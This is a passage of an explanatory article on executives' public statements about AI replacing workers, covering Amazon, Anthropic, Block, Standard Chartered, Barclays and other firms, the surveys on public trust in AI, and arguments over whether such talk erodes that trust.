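# Corporate talk of replacing workers with AI and its effect on public trust in AI

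## What executives say about AI and jobs, and what trust in AI means

Replacement talk means public statements by executives that artificial intelligence (AI) already does, or will do, employees' work. Executives at banks, technology companies and AI laboratories have made many such statements since about 2024. Over the same period, more people have come to expect job losses from AI, and most Americans tell pollsters they have little trust in companies to use it responsibly. Observers disagree about whether replacement talk contributes to this distrust, and whether the distrust contributes to labour disputes and demands for regulation.

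In June 2025 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, sent staff a memo about generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request), which Amazon posted on its website the same day. Most of the memo describes products, including a new version of the Alexa assistant, a shopping assistant with tens of millions of users, and chips for training AI models. Near the end Jassy wrote that Amazon "will need fewer people doing some of the jobs" it then had and more people in other types of jobs, and that he expected the total corporate workforce to shrink in the next few years. In October Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs, and Jassy told investors that AI was not really the reason.

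### Four kinds of statement

Statements about AI and jobs fall into four kinds: forecasts by AI makers, internal "use AI first" instructions that become public, AI attribution (an employer naming AI as a reason for a particular job cut), and denials or reassurances. An outsider would need different information to check each kind.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI laboratory Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. A forecast like this covers a whole economy, names no particular workers, and can't be judged a failure until its period ends. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) saw a "sharp tension" between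 the two men. But Amodei's five years last until 2030, so McCrory's evidence weakens the forecast without refuting it.

Internal instructions are more modest and closer to daily work. In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the online-shop software company Shopify, told staff that teams wanting more people or resources must first show why AI could not do the job, as Fortune (2025) reported. The memo also made AI use part of performance reviews. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO*, Lütke posted it on the social network X a few days later because it was leaking. Such messages seem to leak often. In Techdirt's *CEOs Who Think AI Replaces Their Employees Are Just Bad CEOs* (2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick counted four all-staff emails of this sort that people had forwarded to him within three months. Axios disclosed that it has a similar rule, under which managers must explain why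 AI will not be doing a job before they can fill it. These rules prevent posts from opening without dismissing anyone, so the people who lose most may be those who would have applied.

AI attribution is when a company names AI as a reason for actual job cuts. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Kurtenbach (2026) quoted Dorsey's letter to shareholders: "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company." Such a claim can be checked in principle, since it ties a known number of jobs at one firm to a stated reason, but checking it is hard because the firm holds the records and may have had other reasons too. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted that Block had been restructuring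 since 2024 while its stock lagged, and had already made rolling job cuts. Critics use the term "AI washing" for layoffs that an employer blames on AI but made mainly for other reasons.

Some executives have denied that AI caused layoffs or have softened their predictions of job losses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*, reported Jassy's explanation of the October cuts: "It's culture." In Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025), Jassy said that fast growth had left the company with too many people and too many layers of management, and that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". Taken literally, this is compatible with his June forecast that AI will shrink the workforce in the next few years, so a worker who remembered that memo had little reason to find his explanation comforting.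 Other executives have retreated further. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, described Microsoft's head of AI as the latest leader to walk back comments about automating white-collar work.

### Who hears a statement

A chief executive's message to one audience usually reaches investors, employees, customers and officials, because staff forward memos, reporters listen to investor calls, and shareholder letters are public as soon as they go out. These groups have different things at stake in what the executive says.

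Different audiences read Jassy's memo differently. To an investor, fewer corporate employees means lower costs, and the list of products means new revenue. An employee reads the same passage as a warning about their own job, followed by advice on keeping it by attending workshops, experimenting with AI and getting more done with "scrappier teams". Amazon also sells AI tools to other businesses, and those customers can read the memo as an endorsement, because Amazon trusts the tools enough to plan its own staffing around them. An official in a labour ministry might ignore the products and note that a very large employer expects to need fewer office workers.

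Block's announcement drew the clearest split between investors and staff. The company's shares rose more than 20 percent in premarket trading the next morning, while a follow-up article in Fortune (2026) emphasized that the layoffs had reached even people in AI-focused jobs. Both groups understood the letter equally well, but the savings that benefited investors came from cutting staff.

Amodei hoped the forecast would jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing. But to anyone thinking of buying the software, a prediction that it will soon do the work of half of all junior office staff is also a claim that it works very well. Amodei gave the interview after a day onstage promoting Anthropic's latest model, and Axios pointed out the irony to readers. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction, said AI producers had a duty to be honest about what was coming, and summed up the critics'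 reply as "We don't believe you. You're just hyping it up." In the same interview, Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue AI companies earn from their models, which makes the forecast seem less like a sales pitch. Still, a sincere warning can also promote the product, and listeners have no way to separate the warning from the advertising.

The wider public mostly gets these statements second-hand. The phrase "white-collar bloodbath" is now attached to Amodei's name, but it comes from the Axios headline and text and appears in none of the quotes Axios published from him. Short summaries also tend to drop qualifications such as Jassy's remark that Amazon would need more people in other types of jobs. People may therefore be reacting to something harsher than what the executive said.

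### Three things people can trust or distrust

In surveys, "trust in AI" refers to at least three attitudes: trust in the technology's output, in the businesses that make and use it, and in the government that is supposed to regulate it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured trust in output by asking Americans how much of the time they can trust information generated by AI, and 21 percent answered most or almost all of the time. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked a similar question a few months earlier, and its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) put the share expressing trust at 50 percent. Most of that gap probably comes from the answer options. Nearly half of Quinnipiac's respondents chose "only some of the time", which Quinnipiac counted as low trust, while nearly half of NORC's chose "some trust", which NORC counted as trust.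 Public trust may have been much the same both times.

Trust in businesses is a judgement about their conduct. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey run with Gallup, includes the question "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent answered "a lot" or "some." "Businesses" covers both the firms that build AI and the firms that deploy it, which are mostly different firms. A CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in June 2026 asked only about the builders, and 69 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them to do what is best for their users. The difference matters when executives talk about replacing workers, because Amodei speaks as a maker of AI, Dorsey as an employer, and Jassy as both.

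Trust in government is confidence that the state will regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no such confidence. Another common question is whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. The two are easy to confuse, but someone who thinks the government is doing too little may be very confident that it would regulate AI well if it tried.

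Americans' confidence in government regulation of AI and their confidence in companies have not changed together. Between 2024 and 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, the share of Americans without confidence in government regulation of AI rose by five points, while the share without confidence in companies stayed at 59 percent. Among Democrats, doubt about the government grew by 20 points and doubt about companies by only six. The change of administration in Washington is a likelier explanation than executives' statements.

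Ruth, an invented survey respondent, processes claims for an insurance company. She has used a chatbot every day for a year, checks its answers against the policy documents and rarely catches a mistake, so she tells Quinnipiac that she can trust its information most of the time. In the spring her employer announces that the same chatbot will take over half of her department's claims, without saying who will stay. When Gallup asks how much she trusts businesses to use AI responsibly, she says not at all. She has some confidence in the government to write sensible rules. Her answers are consistent because they concern different things: the chatbot, businesses and the government. Her good opinion of the chatbot even worsens her opinion of the company, since she would have less to fear if the chatbot got claims wrong.

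Suppose a pollster asks Ruth only whether she trusts AI. YouGov (2026) reported that 58 percent of Americans trust it not much or not at all. Ruth would have to choose which of her opinions to give, and nobody reading the result could tell which one she gave. Many people seem to be like her. A survey by the telecoms company TELUS, summarised in HRD's *Workers' trust in AI*, found that 85 percent of Canadians had used an AI tool in the past year and that 34 percent trusted companies that use AI.

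### From a statement to a strike or a vote

The idea that replacement talk damages trust, and that the damage has consequences, is really a chain of five claims:

1. An executive makes a statement about AI and jobs.
2. People hear of it.
3. They change what they expect to happen to jobs.
4. They trust AI, or the businesses and officials responsible for it, less than before.
5. They act on that as workers, customers or voters.

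Each link can fail independently of the others. The statements themselves are the easiest to establish, because the memos, letters and interviews exist. Whether the public has heard them is less certain. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76 percent of Americans had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. But that question covers everything from homework chatbots to science fiction, and a person could have heard a great deal about AI without coming across Jassy's memo.

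People who hear these statements may not believe them. Amodei told Axios, "It sounds crazy, and people just don't believe it." Others may already have expected job losses because they use the tools themselves or know someone who has lost work, so they learn nothing new from the statement. Expectations can also differ between sociotropic concern, which is worry about what AI will do to society or to other people's jobs, and perceived job risk, which is a person's estimate of the chance of losing their own job. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30 percent of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. A statement that shifts sociotropic concern may leave perceived job risk unchanged.

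A gloomier view of jobs doesn't have to lower trust. Listeners might decide that an executive who gives bad news early is more honest than one who hides it, which is roughly what Amodei was counting on. Distrust may also not change what people do. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 51 percent had used AI to research topics that interested them, but only 21 percent mostly trusted its information.

People may also act against AI for reasons that have little to do with jobs. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between the Annenberg Center's late-winter and early-summer surveys of 2026, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country hardly changed. Quinnipiac's respondents who opposed a local data centre mostly cited electricity costs and water use. But Quinnipiac offered them only those two reasons and noise, so its results don't show how many also had layoffs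 in mind.

### What a poll can show and what an experiment can show

Pollsters ask a sample of people the same questions and report how many gave each answer. If the sample is well chosen, the results describe the population accurately. Quinnipiac, for example, interviewed 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Polls do not show why people answered as they did.

In a NORC survey, eight in ten people who used AI daily in their personal lives trusted its information, compared with two in ten of those who never used it. NORC took this as a sign that trust and use reinforce each other. They may, but the same gap could appear if the effect ran only one way, from use to trust or from trust to use. Education could also account for part of the gap, since graduates in the survey were more likely to use AI and to trust it.

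Repeated polls give only limited evidence of whether executives' statements change public opinion. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Amodei's interview, Jassy's memo, the Amazon layoffs and Dorsey's letter all came between those dates and may have contributed. But the share using AI for research also rose, from 37 to 51 percent, and people who had seen a chatbot do part of their work may have concluded on their own that AI would reduce jobs. The Annenberg Center interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, so any change in the answers came from people changing their minds rather than from a different sample. However, all of them had lived through the same four months of news, and there was no comparable group that had missed it.

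A survey experiment creates a comparison group. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 2,000 people to read either a chief executive's announcement that AI will replace staff or an announcement from the same company that does not mention jobs. Everyone then answers the same questions about employment and trust. Random assignment spreads heavy AI users, graduates, Democrats and recently laid-off people about evenly across both groups, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. With more groups, the researcher could compare a forecast of job losses with a denial, or ask about the chatbot and the employer separately.

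Participants in this kind of experiment read one passage, once, and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas people normally hear talk of replacing workers over months, mixed with other news and arguments among colleagues. The result also depends on what the comparison group reads. Because the researcher gives everyone the text, the experiment cannot show whether people come across such statements in ordinary life. It tests whether hearing them changes what people expect, and whether those expectations affect their trust in AI. Finding out whether anyone then joins a strike, stops using a product or votes differently requires records of what people did.

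## What banks and technology companies announced, 2024 to 2026

Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that earns most of its revenue in Asia, presented a new strategy to investors in Hong Kong on 19 May 2026. The strategy covered profit targets, wealthy clients and a rebuilt computer system, but the public heard mainly that Bill Winters, the chief executive, had said the bank was replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment. Within four days, a former president of Singapore had rebuked Winters, regulators had reportedly questioned the bank, and Winters had apologised.

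### Standard Chartered's plan and Winters's phrase

In its key messages for the media, Standard Chartered (2026) promised to cut "corporate functions" roles by more than 15 percent by 2030 and to use more automation and AI. Tanuj Kapilashrami, the chief operating officer, told investors that these functions meant technology, operations and all the support areas.

The bank stated the cut as a percentage, so journalists worked out the number of jobs and got different answers. Aaj TV's *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026), a Reuters story, gave more than 7,000. AJ Bell's *StanChart to axe jobs amid greater AI usage* gave at least 7,800, and a day later Reuters' *StanChart CEO seeks to reassure staff over 'lower value human capital' comment* (2026) gave nearly 8,000. The higher figures are closer, since Bloomberg had counted 52,271 people in these roles at the end of 2025, and 15 percent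 of that is 7,841. The bank said "more than" 15 percent, so 7,841 is a minimum.

A bank can remove a role without dismissing the person in it, though Reuters called the cuts redundancies. According to Standard Chartered's (2026) transcript of the investor session, Kapilashrami said existing staff had filled over half of the bank's new jobs in the previous year, up from less than 30 percent eighteen months earlier. How many people lose their jobs therefore depends on how many new jobs the bank creates and where. Winters expected the back-office centres in Chennai, Bengaluru, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw to lose the most roles.

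Accounts differ on where Winters used the phrase. Many reports place it at the investor event, but Reuters wrote that Winters was speaking to reporters, and a bank employee told The National (2026) that it came up at a media briefing, in answer to a question about the bank's workforce mix. Winters later posted a transcript of the passage, which Caproasia's *$57 Billion Standard Chartered Bank CEO Bill Winters Issues Apology* (2026) reproduced in full. It begins with the bank's new core banking system in Hong Kong. Winters said that such a replacement happens once in forty years and that this one had taken two and a half years. According to Winters, the employees who would lose their jobs had helped to get it right, knowing what it meant for them. The bank had started retraining them as early as it could, and those who preferred to leave took severance when the work was finished. Winters then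 said, "It's replacing, in some cases, lower value, human capital" with the financial and investment capital the bank was putting in.

Economists use "human capital" to mean workers' skills and knowledge, and Winters was contrasting it with money spent on software. The rest of the passage is considerate towards the staff and supports the claim that the bank gave them notice and choices, but it does less to justify the phrase. "Lower value" describes the employees' own skills and knowledge, so a clerk in Chennai could fairly take it as a personal judgement. The employee who spoke to The National read the remark more kindly, as being about a shift to higher-value work and "not a comment on people", but Winters had not put it that way.

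The transcript also contains no mention of AI. Winters's example was the bank's move from an old mainframe computer to a modern platform, which is ordinary automation. *After receiving backlash, the CEO of Standard Chartered apologizes* (Burleigh, 2026, in Fortune) added "[AI]" as the subject of the sentence, and the headline of Bloomberg's story, *StanChart CEO says AI to replace 'lower-value human capital'* (Choudhury and Wong), made the same connection. The journalists had grounds for it, because Winters said at the same briefing that the bank had "job role reductions in favour of the machines" and that these would accelerate with AI. Still, the sentence that made him notorious for wanting to replace people with AI described a software migration, and few people who saw only the headline could have known that.

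Winters also said "it's not cost cutting", and Kapilashrami told investors much the same. That may have been true of their main aim, since the bank had just reported record quarterly income and wanted to grow. But the bank also told investors that its costs would fall from 63 percent of income in 2025 to about 57 percent in 2028, partly by shrinking its corporate functions. Kapilashrami more accurately called the cost targets an outcome of the work.

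Kapilashrami discussed the same subject without causing offence. Katherine Lei, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, said that some existing staff might not suit the new model, and asked how the bank would handle layoffs when American technology companies were cutting as much as 20 percent of their workforces. Kapilashrami answered that AI would affect every job at the bank, including the executives' own, and that few jobs would disappear entirely, but that the plan still meant "people's jobs are going to be impacted". The answer was at least as blunt about the consequences as Winters's remark, but it did not rank the staff.

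Investors barely reacted to Standard Chartered's announcement of job cuts and new profit targets. Li (2026), in *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030*, reported that the bank's Hong Kong shares rose 2.3 percent when trading opened, while the wider market was flat. In London the shares slipped by between 0.2 and 0.5 percent that morning, and analysts said the profit targets were at the cautious end of what they had expected. Because the bank announced the cuts and targets together, it is impossible to tell from the share price what investors thought of the cuts alone. The movements were much smaller than the jump of more than 20 percent that followed Block's layoffs in February.

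### The criticism and the apology

Halimah Yacob, Singapore's president until 2023, responded on Facebook on the day of the event. She called the comments "disturbing" and "demeaning" and asked the bank to "carry out retrenchments humanely", Banking Dive reported. Halimah accepted that there would be retrenchments but objected to how the bank spoke of its workers and how it would treat them.

In a memo to staff on Wednesday, Winters acknowledged that the coverage might be unsettling "when reduced to simple headlines or a quote out of context" and assured them that lost roles reflected "changes in the work, not the value of our people". On Thursday Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase and a friend of Winters, told Bloomberg that the wording had been "inartful".

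Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore had raised the comment with the bank and that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority had asked for an explanation. Sunil, Ngui and Li (2026) report in *Regulators question StanChart following CEO Winters' AI comments amid job cuts* that the Hong Kong authority, which can demand an answer, wanted to know whether the bank was using AI as a pretext to cut staff, a practice known as AI washing. Neither authority confirmed the report, and both told Reuters only that they regularly talk to the banks they oversee. The bank said that it would act "in line with regulatory expectations".

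Winters posted twice on LinkedIn that Friday. In the first post, which FStech's *Standard Chartered CEO apologises for calling workforce ‘lower-value human capital’* quoted at length, he defended his remark. He wrote that automation had reshaped work for centuries, and reworded the remark as "lower-value roles are more vulnerable to automation". Hundreds of people reacted. One commenter called "taken out of context" the oldest deflection in the book and said that talk of new skills, from a bank cutting 15 percent of its workforce, "insults people's intelligence". The 15 percent applies only to corporate functions, so the commenter overstated the planned cut. In the second post, Winters shared the transcript and apologised for a "choice of words" that had upset some colleagues, but he did not change the plan.

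These comments come from people who chose to write, so they don't show how the public as a whole felt, but they do show what the critics objected to. Winters said that many other people had been supportive, and some commenters who disliked the wording thanked him for being open about the subject. Simon Peter Leung, a risk and compliance executive who used to work for Standard Chartered, wrote that calling staff lower-value "risks undermining trust and morale" and gives the bank a bad name among job seekers. In survey terms, Leung was expressing concern about trust in a business, and he gave no opinion on whether the technology works.

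In October, Winters said in an interview for CNA's *Standard Chartered CEO calls for AI guardrails* (2026) that human judgment remains key to jobs. On 3 November he spoke at an investment summit in Hong Kong hosted by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the regulator that had reportedly asked about a pretext in May. 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026) and IT之家's *渣打银行CEO温特斯谈AI冲击就业* (2026) both report him saying that the bank had about 100,000 employees, as many as when he joined eleven years earlier, because it had created other jobs to replace some 25,000 that automation had removed. He acknowledged that people were afraid and said that the right training could ease the fear.

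Winters's figure of 100,000 probably included contractors. Reuters had put the bank's staff at nearly 82,000 in May, and Tolomia (2026), in *Standard Chartered CEO walks back his comment about replacing workers with AI*, counted about 81,000 employees and another 17,000 contract workers. It is unclear from either account whether the figure from eleven years earlier also includes contractors.

Even if the totals are right, the two sets of numbers measure different things. The 25,000 is a gross figure that counts every job automation removed, regardless of how many the bank added elsewhere. The cut announced in May is a net fall in the headcount of one part of the bank. Spread over eleven years, 25,000 is about 2,300 jobs a year, and the planned cut comes to fewer than 2,000 a year, so the plan looks slower than the past cuts. But the bank will probably also create some jobs in its corporate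 functions, so it may have to remove many more than 7,841 to shrink them by that number. A steady total also doesn't protect any particular employee's job. Winters added that if people left, the bank could attract new ones. That reassures shareholders, but an operations clerk in Warsaw gains nothing when the bank hires a wealth adviser in Singapore.

### How other banks put it

Winters's peers mostly agreed with the forecast. Dimon told Bloomberg that AI would shrink JPMorgan's workforce "down the road" and called the work that would go "old jobs". The recruitment site eFinancialCareers found both men's phrases rude and said that only Winters had suffered for his (*Jamie Dimon says "old jobs;" Bill Winters says "lower value human capital"*). The wording probably explains part of the difference in reaction, because "old" describes the job and "lower-value" seemed to describe the person. But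 Dimon also gave no number or date, and said that society would have to think about what to do if the change came too fast. No JPMorgan employee could conclude from this that their own job would disappear by 2030. John Waldron, the president of Goldman Sachs, had recently gone further in one respect, calling parts of the firm's traditional operations a "human assembly line" ready for automation.

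Georges Elhedery, the chief executive of HSBC, spoke a day after Winters. Daily Sabah's *HSBC CEO appeals to staff not to fight AI* quoted Elhedery as wanting employees to be "not fighting us" and promising that AI could make them "more productive versions of themselves". He also said generative AI would destroy certain jobs and create new ones. In October Bloomberg reported that HSBC planned to cut about half of the management and specialist positions in its British wealth division as part of a wider push to use AI.

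Barclays changed its message over the same five months. In May its chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, distanced himself from Winters by saying a job is "much more than a collection of tasks". On 22 October the bank announced that its restructuring would eliminate about 5,000 jobs, 5 percent of its workforce, 1,000 of which had already gone. *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) reported that Barclays expected the programme to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027. About 60 percent of the restructuring concerned support functions, where the finance director, Anna Cross, said there would be "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive".

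Barclays attributed only part of the cut to AI. Cross also mentioned better customer-facing technology, which had reduced the work reaching call centres by 10 percent in a year, and changes to branch staffing. Venkatakrishnan called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". In *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026), Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, said it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 job losses to AI, since Barclays was also cutting costs and modernising its technology.

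Barclays drew criticism despite its modest wording. Unite, the bank staff union, accused it of using the technology as an excuse to discard loyal workers, and critics used the "icing" remark against the bank. Winters's critics had mostly believed his explanation but found his choice of word insulting, whereas Unite did not believe Barclays's stated reason.

News coverage has also linked other banks' job cuts to AI, with less encouragement from their executives. *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze* (Norman, November 2026) presented layoffs at both banks as signs of the same trend. 凤凰网 included Citigroup's plan to cut 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026 in its account of AI spreading through banking. Citigroup had announced that plan in January 2024 as part of a reorganisation. A reader in late 2026 might take all of these for AI layoffs, even though Citigroup's began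 before most banks had done much with generative AI.

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, became more reassuring about AI and jobs. According to 凤凰网, it said in 2025 that AI would reduce its workforce by 10 percent over three years. In August 2026 the bank's head of human resources, Lee Yan Hong, told Cheong (2026) in *Ask what AI can do for you* that AI was less a crisis than an opportunity for leaders, and that DBS was hiring more people for AI and data roles. 信報's *星展:AI非為取代人手而來 重要是如何利用帶來雙贏* reported that in October the chief executive, Tan Su Shan, said AI was "not here to fire people". Tan also said that some types of job would certainly disappear and that it was hard to tell whether banks would end up with more staff or fewer. These remarks were much less definite than the forecast of a 10 percent cut, but Tan did not withdraw that figure.

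Winters was the one who had to apologise, although Standard Chartered's cuts were less than half the size of Citigroup's 20,000. Some bankers avoided the risk by denying that AI was affecting jobs. Norman (2026) recalled in *From mild to wild* that, on the day of Winters's remark, a senior banker at another institution insisted to London journalists over lunch that AI was having no material effect on jobs. Meanwhile, Morgan Stanley analysts were forecasting that AI could eliminate more than 200,000 European banking jobs within five years.

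### What technology companies claimed

Technology executives had talked this way earlier, and more cheerfully. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The number is an estimate of how many people the same work would have needed, not a count of people who lost their jobs. Klarna's workforce did fall by about 1,000 by 2024, mainly because the company stopped recruiting in late 2023 and staff left voluntarily. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, boasted of doing "much more with less" and said that AI could already do every job that people have.

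In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the quality of its customer service had suffered. He said the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. He did not extend this retreat to AI in general. Later in 2025 he had an AI version of himself present the company's quarterly results. He also complained to Bloomberg that other technology executives were avoiding the subject of "a massive shift" coming to office work in banking and other industries.

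Luis von Ahn, head of the language-learning company Duolingo, retreated faster. In April 2025 he posted an email telling staff that Duolingo would be "AI first". The company would phase out contractors whose work AI could do, and teams could hire only if AI could not do the job. After a week of public anger, he wrote, "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do". The two statements are compatible if "employees" excludes contractors, whom the email had threatened most directly.

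Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce made the most specific claim. He said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) taking over the work. He said agents now handled about half of Salesforce's customer interactions and people handled the other half. Unlike Klarna's 700, Benioff's figures describe a change in the actual headcount of a named department, though the change alone does not show that the agents caused it.

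Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut about 700 jobs in May 2026. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, presented the cut as a step towards smaller "AI-native" teams, which design their work around AI from the start. The term describes the company he wanted to build and does not imply that AI was already doing the work of the people laid off.

### A more careful tone in 2026

Chief executives' forecasts of job losses peaked in 2025. A few weeks after Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told the Aspen Ideas Festival that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Ford buys AI but, unlike Anthropic, does not sell AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted in his June essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that whole classes of jobs would go away, but also that the world would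 grow rich enough to consider new policies. A year later the AI companies sounded calmer. Microsoft's head of AI had softened earlier comments about automating office work, and Anthropic's head of economics had found no material rise in unemployment.

Employers also became more careful. In August 2026 Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* contrasted the boasts of Klarna and Salesforce with how executives were by then announcing cuts. When the online marketplace Etsy cut 220 jobs that month, its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, said the cuts "weren't driven by AI" but that AI was changing the skills Etsy needed. Jack Conte of Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers directly, laid off 20 percent of staff. He said the decision did not rest on a belief that AI could replace humans, but also that AI had "fundamentally transformed" how Patreon operates. Microsoft cut 4,800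 roles in July, and its chief people officer, Amy Coleman, wrote that they were "not being replaced by AI" but that AI is changing how work gets done.

An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had deliberately worded its statement this way to acknowledge "two truths." Both can be true. Suppose a company dismisses twenty people whose skills it no longer wants and hires ten who are good at using AI. No machine has taken over any one person's job, so "not replaced by AI" is accurate. But the company also has ten fewer employees because of AI, and an executive with Armstrong's outlook could have announced the same change as a move to AI-native teams. The people who lost their jobs would notice little difference between the two announcements. Such statements are therefore an unreliable guide to how many jobs AI has taken, because they partly reflect how communications departments prefer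 to describe job cuts.

The evidence for a change of tone comes from examples that journalists picked, and it is mixed. In May 2026 Bloomberg's reporters saw a "growing candor" among financial leaders, who had previously described AI as a help to workers and now admitted that it would replace some of them. Three months later Axios saw growing caution, mainly among technology companies. Both could be right, because banks began to talk about replacing workers later. Klarna and Salesforce made their boldest claims in 2024 and 2025, when most banks were still talking about assisting staff. By the time Winters spoke plainly about machines taking over roles, technology companies were learning to avoid the subject. The caution was also far from universal. In the summer of 2026 US employers were still citing AI more often than any other reason for layoffs, and in October Barclays explicitly told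 investors that AI meant fewer developers.

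## Three views of what the talk does to public opinion

AI executives and their critics mostly agree that the American public distrusts AI companies, but they disagree about the cause and the remedy. Some blame the talk of replacing workers and want executives to describe AI more hopefully or say less about lost jobs. Others think executives owe the public a plain warning, even if they lose goodwill by giving it. Many of the industry's critics hold that people judge companies by their conduct and by who gains from it, so a new message will fail if the conduct stays the same.

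### The case for restraint

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, is the best-known advocate of restraint. He complained in Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'* that "very well-respected people" had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. TechSpot quoted him as saying that "90% of the messaging" was pessimistic and scared people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. The 90 percent sounds like a figure of speech. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said on a podcast that AI chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*.

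The investor Gavin Baker claimed that warnings from Dario Amodei of Anthropic had fed the American backlash against AI, especially against data centres (Сизов, 2026, *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*). Baker thought that someone about to run one of the world's most important companies should try to be a more positive advocate for the industry.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

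1. Few people can work out for themselves what AI will do to employment, so they rely on what its makers and large employers tell them.
2. Those speakers have mostly described AI as a threat.
3. A frightening description sticks in people's minds even when the speaker means to reassure them.
4. The description exaggerates the danger, because it treats the automation of tasks as the loss of jobs.

Corporate talk of replacing workers with AI has made people fear AI more and trust it less than the facts justify, and executives should change what they say.

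Huang cites radiology as evidence of exaggeration. Ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reported that AI has spread to nearly every part of radiology, yet there is still a shortage of radiologists. Hinton has since admitted giving too much weight to image analysis, which is only one part of the job. Huang therefore tells audiences that AI will remove tasks rather than jobs. In July he told young company founders, "Every single job will change" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Radiology shows that a forecaster can be right about a technology but wrong about its effect on employment. It is only one occupation, though, and newer AI systems can take on many more of the tasks in an office job than a program that reads scans can.

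Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, used the history of airline advertising to argue that naming a danger spreads the fear of it. By the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flying, open water or maintenance work, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijacking and bombing threats. After a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, killing 270 people, airlines stopped using the word "safe" in their marketing. Gioino concluded that Amodei's warnings are effective with engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who see them as diligence, but leave everyone else picturing the danger.

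The airline comparison supports less than Gioino concludes from it. Airlines could keep danger out of their advertisements because regulators were dealing with it, and crews still had to give the safety briefing on every flight. A clerk also cannot opt out of an employer's software the way a nervous passenger could take the train.

The argument's most doubtful assumption is that people get their view of AI from executives. In *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, Rozen (2026) reported that Sacks blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage. If he is right, quieter executives would make little difference. TBPN Digest's *AI needs a Steve Jobs* (2026), a summary of an industry talk show that urged executives to talk about what people can do with AI, listed four common complaints: AI copies protected work, produces poor material, eliminates jobs and uses too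 many resources. Only the complaint about jobs concerns replacement. Sounding hopeful may not earn executives trust either. In a survey that Common Dreams reported, more than two-thirds of respondents distrusted the more hopeful Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to expand AI responsibly, just as they distrusted Amodei.

Advocates of restraint can reply that most people don't tell AI executives apart, so one person's warnings reduce trust in all of them. Gioino's account of an Anthropic television advertisement fits this. The advertisement opened on a burning house, then showed a crowd under facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman of OpenAI took it for satire. Gioino thought ordinary viewers would remember a grim future that all AI companies were bringing about, though the article cites no audience research. If the damage is shared, comparing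 executives' reputations won't reveal it. Researchers would have to compare different years or countries, or people who have and have not heard the warnings.

### The case for candour

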